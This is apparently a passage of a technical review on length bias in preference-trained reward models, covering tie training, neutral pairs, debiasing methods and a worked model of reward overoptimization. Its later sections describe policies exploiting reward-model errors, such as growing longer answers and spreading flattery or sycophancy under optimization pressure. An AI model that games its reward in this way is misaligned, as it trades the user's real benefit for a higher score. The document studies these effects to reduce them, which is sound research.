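Stopping training early can leave a length bias that longer training on the same data would remove. The weights first move in the direction of μ, so the length weight rises if winners are longer for any reason. In the table's middle row, gradient descent raises the length weight to about 0.08 before it returns to zero. When the length weight peaks, the quality weight is only 0.25, compared with its final value of 0.40. A penalty on large weights can also leave some weight on length.

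The simulations in the paper mostly fit this account. Moya and colleagues ran gradient descent on three kinds of artificial data. In one, they drew the feature differences directly, without an annotator. In another, the annotator gave weight to the spurious features, so the correct weights on those features were nonzero. Only the third had correlated features and an annotator who considered just the causal ones. There, the spurious weights overshot and then drifted down. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the linear formula, but one would also expect it if the weights were returning to zero.

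The neural network experiment is a case of noisy quality features. The labels came from a hidden quality variable, which the causal features measured with considerable noise and one spurious feature tracked almost perfectly. The spurious feature was therefore useful for predicting the labels, and more data wouldn't have made the causal features less noisy. In a small demonstration with a reward model, the spurious feature changed only when one causal feature did, so it was impossible to tell from the comparisons which of the two mattered.

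One linear experiment is harder to explain. Its labels depended only on the causal features, yet accuracy fell to just below chance when the spurious features changed sign. A limit on weight size could have left some weight on the spurious features, but with the stated correlation of 0.75, that shouldn't have pushed a linear model's accuracy below chance.

### How different is this from classification?

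Moya and colleagues' derivation reduces DPO to logistic regression on feature differences. This suggests that comparisons change the learning dynamics less than they claim when they call them "fundamentally different" from those of earlier theories of shortcuts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the treatment of the Bradley-Terry model as a special kind of logistic regression back to 1988. Statisticians have long known that omitting or mismeasuring one variable in a regression biases the weights on the variables correlated with it. A classifier that separates entailment from non-entailment would also give weight to word overlap if it couldn't measure meaning well.

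Comparisons offer some protection against spurious cues, because any feature that is the same for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, has a difference of zero and can't predict the winner by itself. An NLI classifier doesn't have this protection, so a topic that happens to appear mostly in contradictions can become a cue for contradiction.

Using comparisons as labels changes how far developers can trust the labels, and whether the numbers behind a prediction matter as well as the prediction itself. It also makes possible a new kind of training example, a pair of equally good responses. The correct probability of preferring either response is 50%, so the pair can teach the reward model to ignore the ways they differ.

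### Tie training

Moya and colleagues turn this into a method called tie training. A tie pair is two responses of equal quality that differ in a biasing feature, for example a short and a long version of the same answer. The developer picks the winner at random and adds the pair to the training data as an ordinary comparison, without changing the loss function.

Random labels train the reward model to score the two versions equally, because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. If the model scores the long version 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the label favors the long version and 2.13 when it favors the short one, an average of 1.13. With equal scores, the loss is always 0.69. If the responses differ only in length, training brings the scores together by shrinking the weight on length. The labels have to be random because always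 favoring the short version would teach the model to prefer short answers.

In the linear theory, ties add nothing to the average difference between winners and losers, since the random labels cancel out. They only increase the mean square of the length differences. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, λ₀ the mean square of the length differences in those comparisons, and s² the mean square in the ties. Then

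length weight with ties / length weight without ties ≤ αλ₀ / ( αλ₀ + (1 − α)s² ).

If 75% of the pairs are ordinary and s² is five times λ₀, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.375. The proof also assumes there are no correlations that strengthen the pull toward the spurious features. When length and quality are uncorrelated, this assumption holds and the ratio equals the bound.

In the worked example, these ties reduce the length weight from +0.27 to +0.08 in the first row of the table and from −0.27 to −0.08 in the last. In the middle row it stays at zero. Ties pull the weight toward zero from either side, whereas balancing the data can overcorrect and create the opposite bias. In the first row, ties also raise the quality weight from 0.27 to 0.36, because quality now accounts for more of the choices.

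All this depends on the tied responses being equal in quality. Moya and colleagues show in simulations that small differences in quality do little damage if the spurious differences are much larger. Biased annotators are a more serious problem. If they value a unit of length as much as a unit of quality, they will judge two responses to be equal when one is a unit longer and a unit worse. Training on that pair with random labels teaches the reward model the same tradeoff, so the bias remains. Correcting annotator bias requires ties from another source, such as more careful judges or rewrites that change an answer's length but not its content.

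### The hotel experiment

To test tie training on a language model, Moya and colleagues generated hotel descriptions and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to choose the better of two hotels for a particular traveler. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined the right choice. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the number of employees, did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data.

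They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the data. In the most informative ties, two hotels of nearly equal quality were at opposite extremes on the seven details. In less informative ties, the details still followed the small remaining difference in quality. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pairs where the correlation was the same as in training, absent, or reversed.

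| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| Less informative ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| Informative ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

The informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points under the reversed correlation, without lowering it when the correlation was unchanged. Extra training data can't be the whole explanation, because the less informative ties helped less. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

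Perhaps surprisingly, the model trained with informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. A likely reason is that in the reversed test, hotels of similar quality also have similar street numbers and building ages, so a small remaining bias rarely changes the model's choice. Without any correlation, hotels of similar quality can differ greatly in these details, so the same bias can change the choice.

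These results are strong, but the experiment resembles HANS more than it does RLHF. The model chose between two given options on a fixed test set, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant, and no policy generated new responses to exploit any remaining bias.

### Choosing which ties to use

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues looked for the ties that reduce the bias most. If the model already gives both responses in a tie the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. If the scores are far apart, training pushes hard against whatever caused the gap. For linear models, they derived a formula for how much each tie reduces the spurious part of the score, but using it requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of the model's reliance on spurious features. A simpler rule is to take the ties with the largest score gaps. Under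 an assumption about how spurious differences are distributed, this is the best rule that uses only the gaps, on average and for small changes.

They tested choosing ties by score gap on a version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the model had to prefer the safer of two responses, and in training the safer one usually contained more emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response stripped of emojis. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed at test time, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% when ties were chosen by score gap and 74.6% when they were chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen by score gap did better than 750 random ones.

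The rule needs a pool of reliable ties, which these tasks provide by construction. It could backfire on natural data, where a large gap between the scores of two supposedly equal responses may mean either that the model is biased or that one response really is better. In the second case, choosing the largest gaps would select the pairs most badly mislabeled as ties and train the model to ignore real differences in quality. The experiments don't test this, and Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work.

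### Neutral pairs in RRM

RRM, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, creates ties from existing data. It pairs a prompt with two responses written for other prompts. Neither answers the question, so RRM labels the pair a tie, with a target probability of 50%, whereas tie training picks a winner at random. RRM also creates pairs in which a response written for the prompt beats one written for another. Length, formatting and stock phrases are largely a matter of chance in both kinds of pair, so nobody has to list the possible biases in advance.

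Liu and colleagues trained one reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it on the original 700,000 comparisons and another on 2.4 million pairs that included the new ones. Each model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is better, without scoring either separately. With the larger dataset, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions, but it fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning.

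They then used each reward model to label pairs of responses and trained a policy on the labeled pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the policy's win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. The average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The length-adjusted win rate also rose with best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. With 64 samples, it went from 40.52% to 62.82%.

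Almost all of the gain came from pairs with a clear winner. When Liu and colleagues removed the neutral pairs (ties) and kept the other additions, the DPO policy still had a win rate of 51.73%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44.

One possible reason is that the neutral pairs teach the reward model to ignore length only when both responses are off topic, which may not carry over to responses that answer the question. The original comparisons remain in the training data, so Liu and colleagues go too far in arguing that training on the added pairs removes any causal effect of features such as length on the preference label. If annotators chose some of the responses in those comparisons for their length, the added pairs make these errors a smaller share of the data but don't correct them.

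## What if the biasing feature comes in degrees and is partly deserved?

Negation and word overlap matter to the correct label in NLI, just as length sometimes matters to the quality of an answer. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts its premise because of the "not", and a classifier that ignored negation would get it wrong.

### Necessary and irrelevant features

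Joshi and colleagues separate cues like "not" from cues that have no bearing on the label, using two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let Y(X = x) be the label that an example would have if someone set its feature X to the value x. The probability of necessity concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label:

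PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y ).

The probability of sufficiency concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y ).

A director's name in a film review has necessity and sufficiency close to zero, because swapping the name doesn't change whether the review is positive. Joshi and colleagues call this an irrelevant feature. They call the word "not" a necessary feature for contradiction. It has high necessity because removing it usually undoes the contradiction, but low sufficiency because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Its necessity is high only on average, since many contradictions contain no negation.

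To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for an irrelevant punctuation mark. The sample is tiny, but the estimate for punctuation is far below the other two.

The figure for overlap needs careful interpretation, because replacing a word in the hypothesis usually changes its meaning too. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor." Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the label neutral. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" also reduces the overlap, but the premise still entails the hypothesis. So overlap looks necessary mainly because most ways of reducing it change the meaning of the hypothesis. Length raises the same problem, since most ways of lengthening an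 answer also change its content.

### Balancing and erasing

Joshi and colleagues then tried two common remedies on a necessary feature, word overlap, and on an irrelevant one. To create the irrelevant feature, they edited MNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!", and 90% of those were labeled neutral.

The first remedy was to balance the data. They split the examples into groups by the feature, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Switching groups made little difference when the feature was punctuation. When it was overlap, a classifier trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap didn't predict the label in the training data. The two groups probably require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on knowing that "the whole week" means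 the same as "the entire week", and a low-overlap one on knowing that northern Canada is cold. This is a harsh test, since a developer would normally train on both groups, but it shows that balanced labels don't guarantee equal performance at every level of a necessary feature.

The second remedy was to erase the feature from the classifier's internal representation. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats. Erasing the punctuation feature hardly affected accuracy on the NLI task. Overlap took about 300 rounds to remove, and accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, though average accuracy over all pairs fell less. A classifier that can't represent which words two sentences share will have difficulty detecting that the second sentence has rearranged them.

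Overlap remained in the representation after both data balancing and product of experts. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a simple classifier could extract a feature from the representation, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. Overlap scored 3.5 after ordinary training, 3.6 after balancing and 4.2 after product of experts. For punctuation, balancing cut the score from 47.6 to 10.2, but product of experts cut it only to 42.9. So a successfully debiased model may still represent a necessary feature, and finding length in a reward model's representation is not by itself evidence of length bias.

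### Informativeness and invariance

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses restaurant reviews to show that you can't tell from correlations which part of a feature's effect is deserved. A feature is informative if knowing it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature, with everything else fixed, never changes the label. Knowing whether a feature is informative doesn't tell you whether the label is invariant to it, or vice versa.

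Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then helps predict a review's sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment. This is the classic spurious correlation, and it won't hold in a town that prefers sushi.

Now suppose half of the positive reviews say the food was delicious and half say it wasn't disappointing, while half of the negative reviews say it was disappointing and half say it wasn't delicious. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it, so the label is not invariant to them. A developer who checked only whether each word correlates with the label would conclude that these words don't matter.

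Gardner and colleagues proposed that every simple correlation between an input feature and a label in language understanding is spurious. In response, Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of "spurious" is possible without knowledge of the task. For example, people know that the actors' names shouldn't determine the sentiment of a film review.

ODIN penalizes the correlation between its quality score and length, so it aims to make length uninformative, which is different from making the score invariant to length. If good answers to most prompts are long, an ideal reward model's scores will correlate with length. If long answers are better for half of the prompts and worse for the other half, the correlation can be zero even though length matters for every prompt.

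### What is different about length

A "not" is either present or absent, so it is clear what removing it means. Length can't be removed in the same way because every response has some, and the effect of adding 100 words can depend on whether the response already has 50 or 900. Word overlap also comes in degrees, and Joshi and colleagues had to define "high" as more than 80% of the hypothesis's words and "low" as less than 20%. But HANS uses only full overlap, whereas a policy can produce a response of almost any length.

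The deserved effect of length also changes with the prompt. A proof with half its steps missing fails, while a yes-or-no question may need only one word. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect people to want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, and a direct answer when they ask what gives garlic its spice. The effect of "not" depends on context too, but grammar determines what it does in a given sentence, whereas how much detail an answer should have is partly a matter of taste.

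Longer responses can also contain more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the judged quality of a response into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. They had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times in a row, which are longer but add no information, won less than half of the comparisons. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones.

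Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects judgements mainly because longer answers contain more information. The models in their experiment are old, and triple repetition is much easier to spot than skilful padding. They measure information by conditional entropy, which reflects how unpredictable the text is, so an irrelevant detail can count as information. Still, the experiment shows why a preference for long answers isn't necessarily a bias.

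Newer results on AI judges leave the same question open. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, adjusting for which model wrote them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average on one set of questions, and the gain reached 3 places on a set of simulated conversations. These figures combine the effect of added medical content with any effect of padding. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a weak link between a response's length and its chance of being preferred by people.

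### Two meanings of "invariant to length"

The effect of length through added content and its effect at fixed content can come apart within a single prompt. Suppose someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and gets three answers:

- Short: "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice."
- Padded: "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Freezing is certainly an option for rice that has already been cooked."
- Informative: "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Cool it within an hour, and later reheat it until steaming hot."

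The last two answers both have 18 words. Suppose the advice in the informative answer is worth one point, and an ordinary reward model also gives half a point to any answer of that length. The table shows two ways to correct the model.

| Answer | Ordinary score | Fixed-content effect removed | Whole length effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Informative | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

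"Invariant to length" could describe the reward model after either correction. In the third column, padding doesn't change the score, and the informative answer keeps the point it earned. In the last column, long answers score the same on average as short ones because the correction takes half a point from the useful advice and penalizes the padded answer for its length.

This is overcorrection, meaning debiasing that removes some or all of a feature's deserved effect and so lowers true quality. It also changes what a policy learns. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy should multiply the informative answer's probability relative to the short one's by 7.4. After the larger correction, it multiplies that ratio by only 2.7.

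Ignoring length when two answers have the same content isn't always right either. If the user had asked for an answer in under ten words, only the short answer would comply. Many readers would also mark the padded answer down a little for wasting their time.

Most preference datasets don't include both a padded and an informative version of every answer, so debiasing methods have to assume how much of the length effect is deserved.

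### Fitting a curve

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao and colleagues treat length as a quantity. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the relation between length and score, and use the fitted relation to correct the reward model. Unlike a straight line, the fitted curve can rise steeply for short responses and then flatten. They report that policies trained with the corrected reward model are less verbose and have a higher length-controlled win rate, a measure that adjusts for differences in length.

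The method treats the fitted relation between length and score as bias. If longer responses score higher because they contain more useful content, the curve will include that deserved effect. A more flexible curve removes the effect of length more thoroughly, along with the deserved part. The length-controlled win rate may not reveal the damage, since its adjustment can also remove some of the credit for useful content.

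A single curve also can't follow differences between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts ask for proofs, where each extra 100 words deserves one point, and half are yes-or-no questions, where extra words deserve nothing. The reward model adds an undeserved half point per 100 words to both. If lengths vary equally within the two groups, the average slope is one point, and subtracting it gives these results, in points per 100 words:

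| Prompt | Deserved | Ordinary reward model | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The correction brings the average slope to exactly zero, but it removes half of the deserved effect of length for proofs and creates a bias against length for yes-or-no questions. Fein and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that model the relation between length and reward, including Zhao and colleagues' method. Such methods typically correct a statistic pooled over all prompts, and the correction may not carry over to choosing between responses to one prompt. Where answers can be checked, developers can avoid removing credit for correctness by estimating the length effect separately for right and wrong answers, as *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does.

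### Restoring length according to the prompt

Bu and colleagues' method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), starts like ODIN, with one head for quality and one for length. But it keeps the length head, and a third component reads the prompt x and decides how much length should count:

score = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y).

The reward model learns w(x) from the comparisons, along with everything else, without labels for prompt type. ALBM therefore assumes that length is deserved to the extent that the prompt predicts how much annotators like it.

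Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with training on a dataset balanced so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. The errors in the table are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model disagreed with the annotator. The last column gives the average response length after PPO. The starting policy averaged 198.

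| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter response won | Errors when the longer response won | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 64.2 | 19.5 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 228 |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer response won "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". Lamparth and colleagues therefore describe balancing and ODIN as more than doubling the failure rate on length-sensitive prompts. But the split depends only on whether the longer response won, so it does not distinguish kinds of prompt. Even a yes-or-no question counts as length-sensitive if the annotator chose the longer answer.

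We would also expect a higher error rate on these pairs from any reward model that stops using length as a cue. The error rates imply that annotators preferred the longer response about 59% of the time, so always picking it would be about 59% accurate, as good as balancing and slightly better than ODIN. These methods may have lost accuracy because they removed useful content, or because they correctly ignored annotators' undeserved preference for length. Held-out comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations.

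The policies are better evidence of overcorrection. With balanced data, the policy's responses became much shorter than before PPO. GPT-4o preferred them to the responses of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model in 25% of cases and preferred the ordinary policy's in 45%. Against the same ordinary policy, ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. ALBM's responses were shorter than the ordinary policy's, so a preference for long answers can't explain why GPT-4o favored them.

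ALBM's accuracy advantage is less consistent. It was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on a second dataset of conversations (65.1% to 63.4%) but less accurate on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% to 60.7%). It was also slightly less accurate when Bu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B or Vicuna-13B.

The method can reward length too much or too little. If annotators like long answers to cooking questions for no good reason, w(x) will learn that preference and restore the bias. If w(x) underestimates how much detail a prompt needs, the score will omit deserved credit, because training pushes the quality head toward zero correlation with length. Since w(x) depends only on the prompt, it can't distinguish the padded answer about rice from the informative one, so any distinction must come from the two heads.

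### Rewriting the responses

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) try to separate content from length by having a language model rewrite responses. Some rewrites keep the content and change the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

Kim and colleagues took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer response had won and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewritten pairs. They used the rewrites with the same content to find biased judgements. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If its preference usually reverses when A and B are rewritten at other lengths, they conclude that it had preferred A for its length. By this test, 47% of the comparisons were biased. Some of these reversals may be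 noise, since a reward model that chose at random would also reverse its preference about half the time.

For each biased comparison, they shorten A to the length of B and train the reward model to prefer B. They also train it to prefer A to an equally long version of A with worse content. The method thus assumes that length deserves no credit of its own and that the reward model can learn the value of content from responses of similar length.

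The method also assumes that the rewriting worked. If shortening A removed something useful, B may now have the better content, and the method would treat a deserved preference for A as length bias. A classifier checked whether the rewrites had changed only what they were meant to change. It passed about 99% of them, so either it was very lenient or few rewrites had changed anything else. Rewriting can also change the content without making it worse, as when "Studying improves cognitive skills" became "Reading books enhances memory and focus." "Similar length" is also loosely defined, because all responses from 377 to 5,220 tokens fall into one category.

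Another difficulty is that equal-length pairs put no direct pressure on a linear model's length weight, because the loss depends on length only through the difference between the two responses, which is zero. Tie pairs do put pressure on it, because their responses differ in length. A neural network has no separate length weight, so training on equal-length pairs can still change how it responds to length, but this method is less direct than the name "counterfactual" might suggest.

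The results for the reward model are weak. Kim and colleagues debiased an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters by fine-tuning it, then tested it on RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, and every category ended up within three points of chance. They also tested it on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using only pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is no better than random guessing. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would have scored 100%, so this test can't detect overcorrection.

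The policy did much better than one would expect from these scores. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, PPO with the original reward model had a win rate of 28.5% and an average response length of 2,048. With the debiased reward model, the win rate rose to 32.6% and the average length fell to 1,118. The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 19.0% to 37.2%. Shorter responses alone don't explain this, because ODIN's policy averaged 1,026 and won only 11.3%. The debiased reward model had probably learned something useful about the policy's own responses that the benchmark pairs didn't measure.

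### Erasing only the fixed-content effect

Fein and colleagues also use rewrites, but they compare concise correct answers with padded versions of the same answers. They average the differences between the two versions in the reward model's final internal representation to find a direction that corresponds to padding. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score, so the model doesn't need retraining.

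Joshi and colleagues found that erasing overlap damaged an NLI classifier, but Fein and colleagues' change to the reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The comparison isn't exact, but one likely reason for the smaller effect is that Fein and colleagues removed a single direction, which they found by varying length while keeping the answer correct. Removing it can leave much of the model's information about useful content intact.

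The correction can also either lower or raise the correlation between length and score. It lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa reward model, which favored padding, and raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 in one of the newer reward models that penalized padding. A method that always pushed the correlation toward zero would have made the newer model's overcorrection worse.

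## Why does a small remaining bias matter more once a policy is optimized?

If word overlap still causes a debiased classifier to misclassify 1% of a challenge set, its accuracy on that set is one point lower. That 1% won't grow to 10% unless people write new items against the classifier, as they do for adversarially collected NLI data. When a policy is optimized against a reward model, the policy produces the new items. If the reward model scores long responses even slightly too high, the policy learns to write longer ones, and the reward model ends up scoring lengths that were rare when its developers tested it.

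### How far a feature moves

Because the optimal policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), one can calculate the effect exactly in a simple case. Describe each response to a prompt by a list of features φ, such as its quality and its length. Suppose these features follow a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and that the score is a weighted sum of them, r = wᵀφ. Here Σ describes single responses, whereas in the theory of Moya and colleagues it described the differences between winners and losers. The optimal policy's distribution of features is then proportional to

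exp( −½ (φ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − m) + wᵀφ/β ).

Completing the square turns this, up to a constant factor, into

exp( −½ (φ − m − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − m − Σw/β) ).

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance as before, and its mean has moved by Σw/β. Lamparth and colleagues use the same result in their proofs. For length, it says

change in average length = [ weight on length × variance of length + Σₖ (weight on feature k × covariance of k with length) ] / β,

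where the sum runs over the other features. A small weight can therefore move length a long way if the reference policy's responses vary a lot in length. Length can also move when its own weight is zero, because it goes along with any rewarded feature that it correlates with, and pressure can pass to a second undesired feature in the same way. The KL strength β scales every movement equally, so raising it shortens the policy's path without changing its direction.

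A similar rule holds without the Gaussian assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the average of any bounded feature g changes by exactly

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where both the covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are taken under the reference policy. When optimization is weak, this is close to Cov(g, r)/β, which is the Gaussian result. Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a response either shows such a behavior or doesn't, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's frequency under the reference policy. A behavior that the reference policy almost never shows is therefore slow to spread.

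Suppose 10% of responses open with flattery, and the reward model gives them one extra point but otherwise scores them like the rest. Optimizing the policy with β = 0.5 raises their share to 45%. With half the bonus, it still rises to 23%. Unlike length, this share has a natural ceiling of 100%. Shapira and colleagues warn that the direction of the change can reverse as optimization pressure grows, because a few responses with very high scores dominate the average of exp(r/β). A developer who compared only the average scores of flattering and plain responses could then predict the wrong direction.

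### A turning point

To see how a small bias can lower true quality, take two independent features. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and length a standard deviation of 3, measured from the reference policy's average in units of, say, 50 words. The reward model's score is

quality + b · length,

where b is the residual bias. The true value of a response is

quality − 0.05 · length²,

so responses that are much longer or shorter than usual lose value.

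Write x for 1/β, the optimization pressure. The policy's average quality rises by x, and its average length by 9bx, because the variance of length is 9. The spread of lengths doesn't change, so the average of length² rises by (9bx)². The true value therefore changes by

x − 0.05 · (9bx)² = x − 4.05b²x².

With b = 0.3, this is x − 0.3645x². It peaks at x = 1.37 and returns to zero at x = 2.74. The table compares this bias with a bias half as large and with no bias.

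| Pressure x | b = 0.3 | b = 0.15 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1.37 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 2.74 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.74 |
| 5.49 | −5.50 | 2.74 | 5.49 |
| 10.97 | −32.9 | 0 | 10.97 |

The bias hardly matters early on, because the gain in quality grows in proportion to x and the loss from length grows in proportion to x². Later, the loss outweighs the gain. Halving the bias allows four times as much optimization pressure before the true value starts to fall, and makes the largest achievable gain four times as large. Debiasing is well worth doing, but it only moves the turning point, and a developer who optimizes harder because the reward model is better can still go past it.

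The difference is even larger when measured by KL divergence. The optimal policy has a divergence of 1.7 at the first turning point and 18.1 at the second. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so it needs 14 samples to reach 1.7 and roughly 200 million to reach 18.1.

A developer can't find the turning point by measuring accuracy on pairs of responses. With b = 0.3, the reward model picks the higher-quality of two responses from the reference policy about 77% of the time, and with b = 0.15 about 87%. These figures are the same at every value of x. They stay the same even on responses from the optimized policy, because optimization moves the average response without changing the spread. To see the decline, a developer would have to measure the true value of the optimized policy's responses, including how much their length lowers it.

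### When the bias stays harmless

The example assumes Gaussian features, a linear score and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real responses can't have negative length, and most systems cap how long they can be. A neural reward model's score might also level off for very long responses, which would stop the growth, or it might rise faster outside the range of its training data.

If extra length did not make a response worse for the reader, true value would equal quality, which rises by x regardless of the bias. The bias would only waste some of the policy's movement. With b = 0.3, a policy at a given KL divergence would gain 74% as much quality as it would with an unbiased score. The turning point comes later if the reference policy's responses are similar in length. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, it moves from x = 1.37 to x = 111, far beyond the pressure in the table.

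A correlation between length and quality makes the problem worse. If the correlation is 0.5, average length rises by 1.5x even when the reward model gives length no weight, and the true value peaks at x = 4.44. Holding length steady would require the score to give length a weight of −1/6, and quality would then rise by only 0.75x. Because the score omits the cost of excessive length, a reward model can have no length bias in the usual sense and still lead to answers that are too long.

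The tails of the error matter too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error in the reward has light tails (extreme errors are very rare), weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found them consistent with light tails. But the features in the worked example also have light tails, and true value still falls without limit because length raises the score and lowers the value. The light-tail result therefore can't cover errors that are tied to true value in this way.

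### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed such a turning point in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

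If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d · (a − c·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The worked example has the same form. With b = 0.3, its true value changes by 1.05d − 0.40d².

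The agreement in form doesn't show that length caused the decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that the term with a comes from random error in the reward model, which reduces the gain from optimization without reversing it, and that the term with c comes from responses unlike the training data. They give length as an example of the second. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, but they didn't separate the effect of length from other errors.

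In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. We would expect this if the penalty coefficient β determines how far the policy moves and the reward model determines the direction, although they note that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Policy size had little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. These were GPT-3 models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how well current policies find errors in a reward model.

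Later work has extended these results to other methods and to different amounts of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on length.

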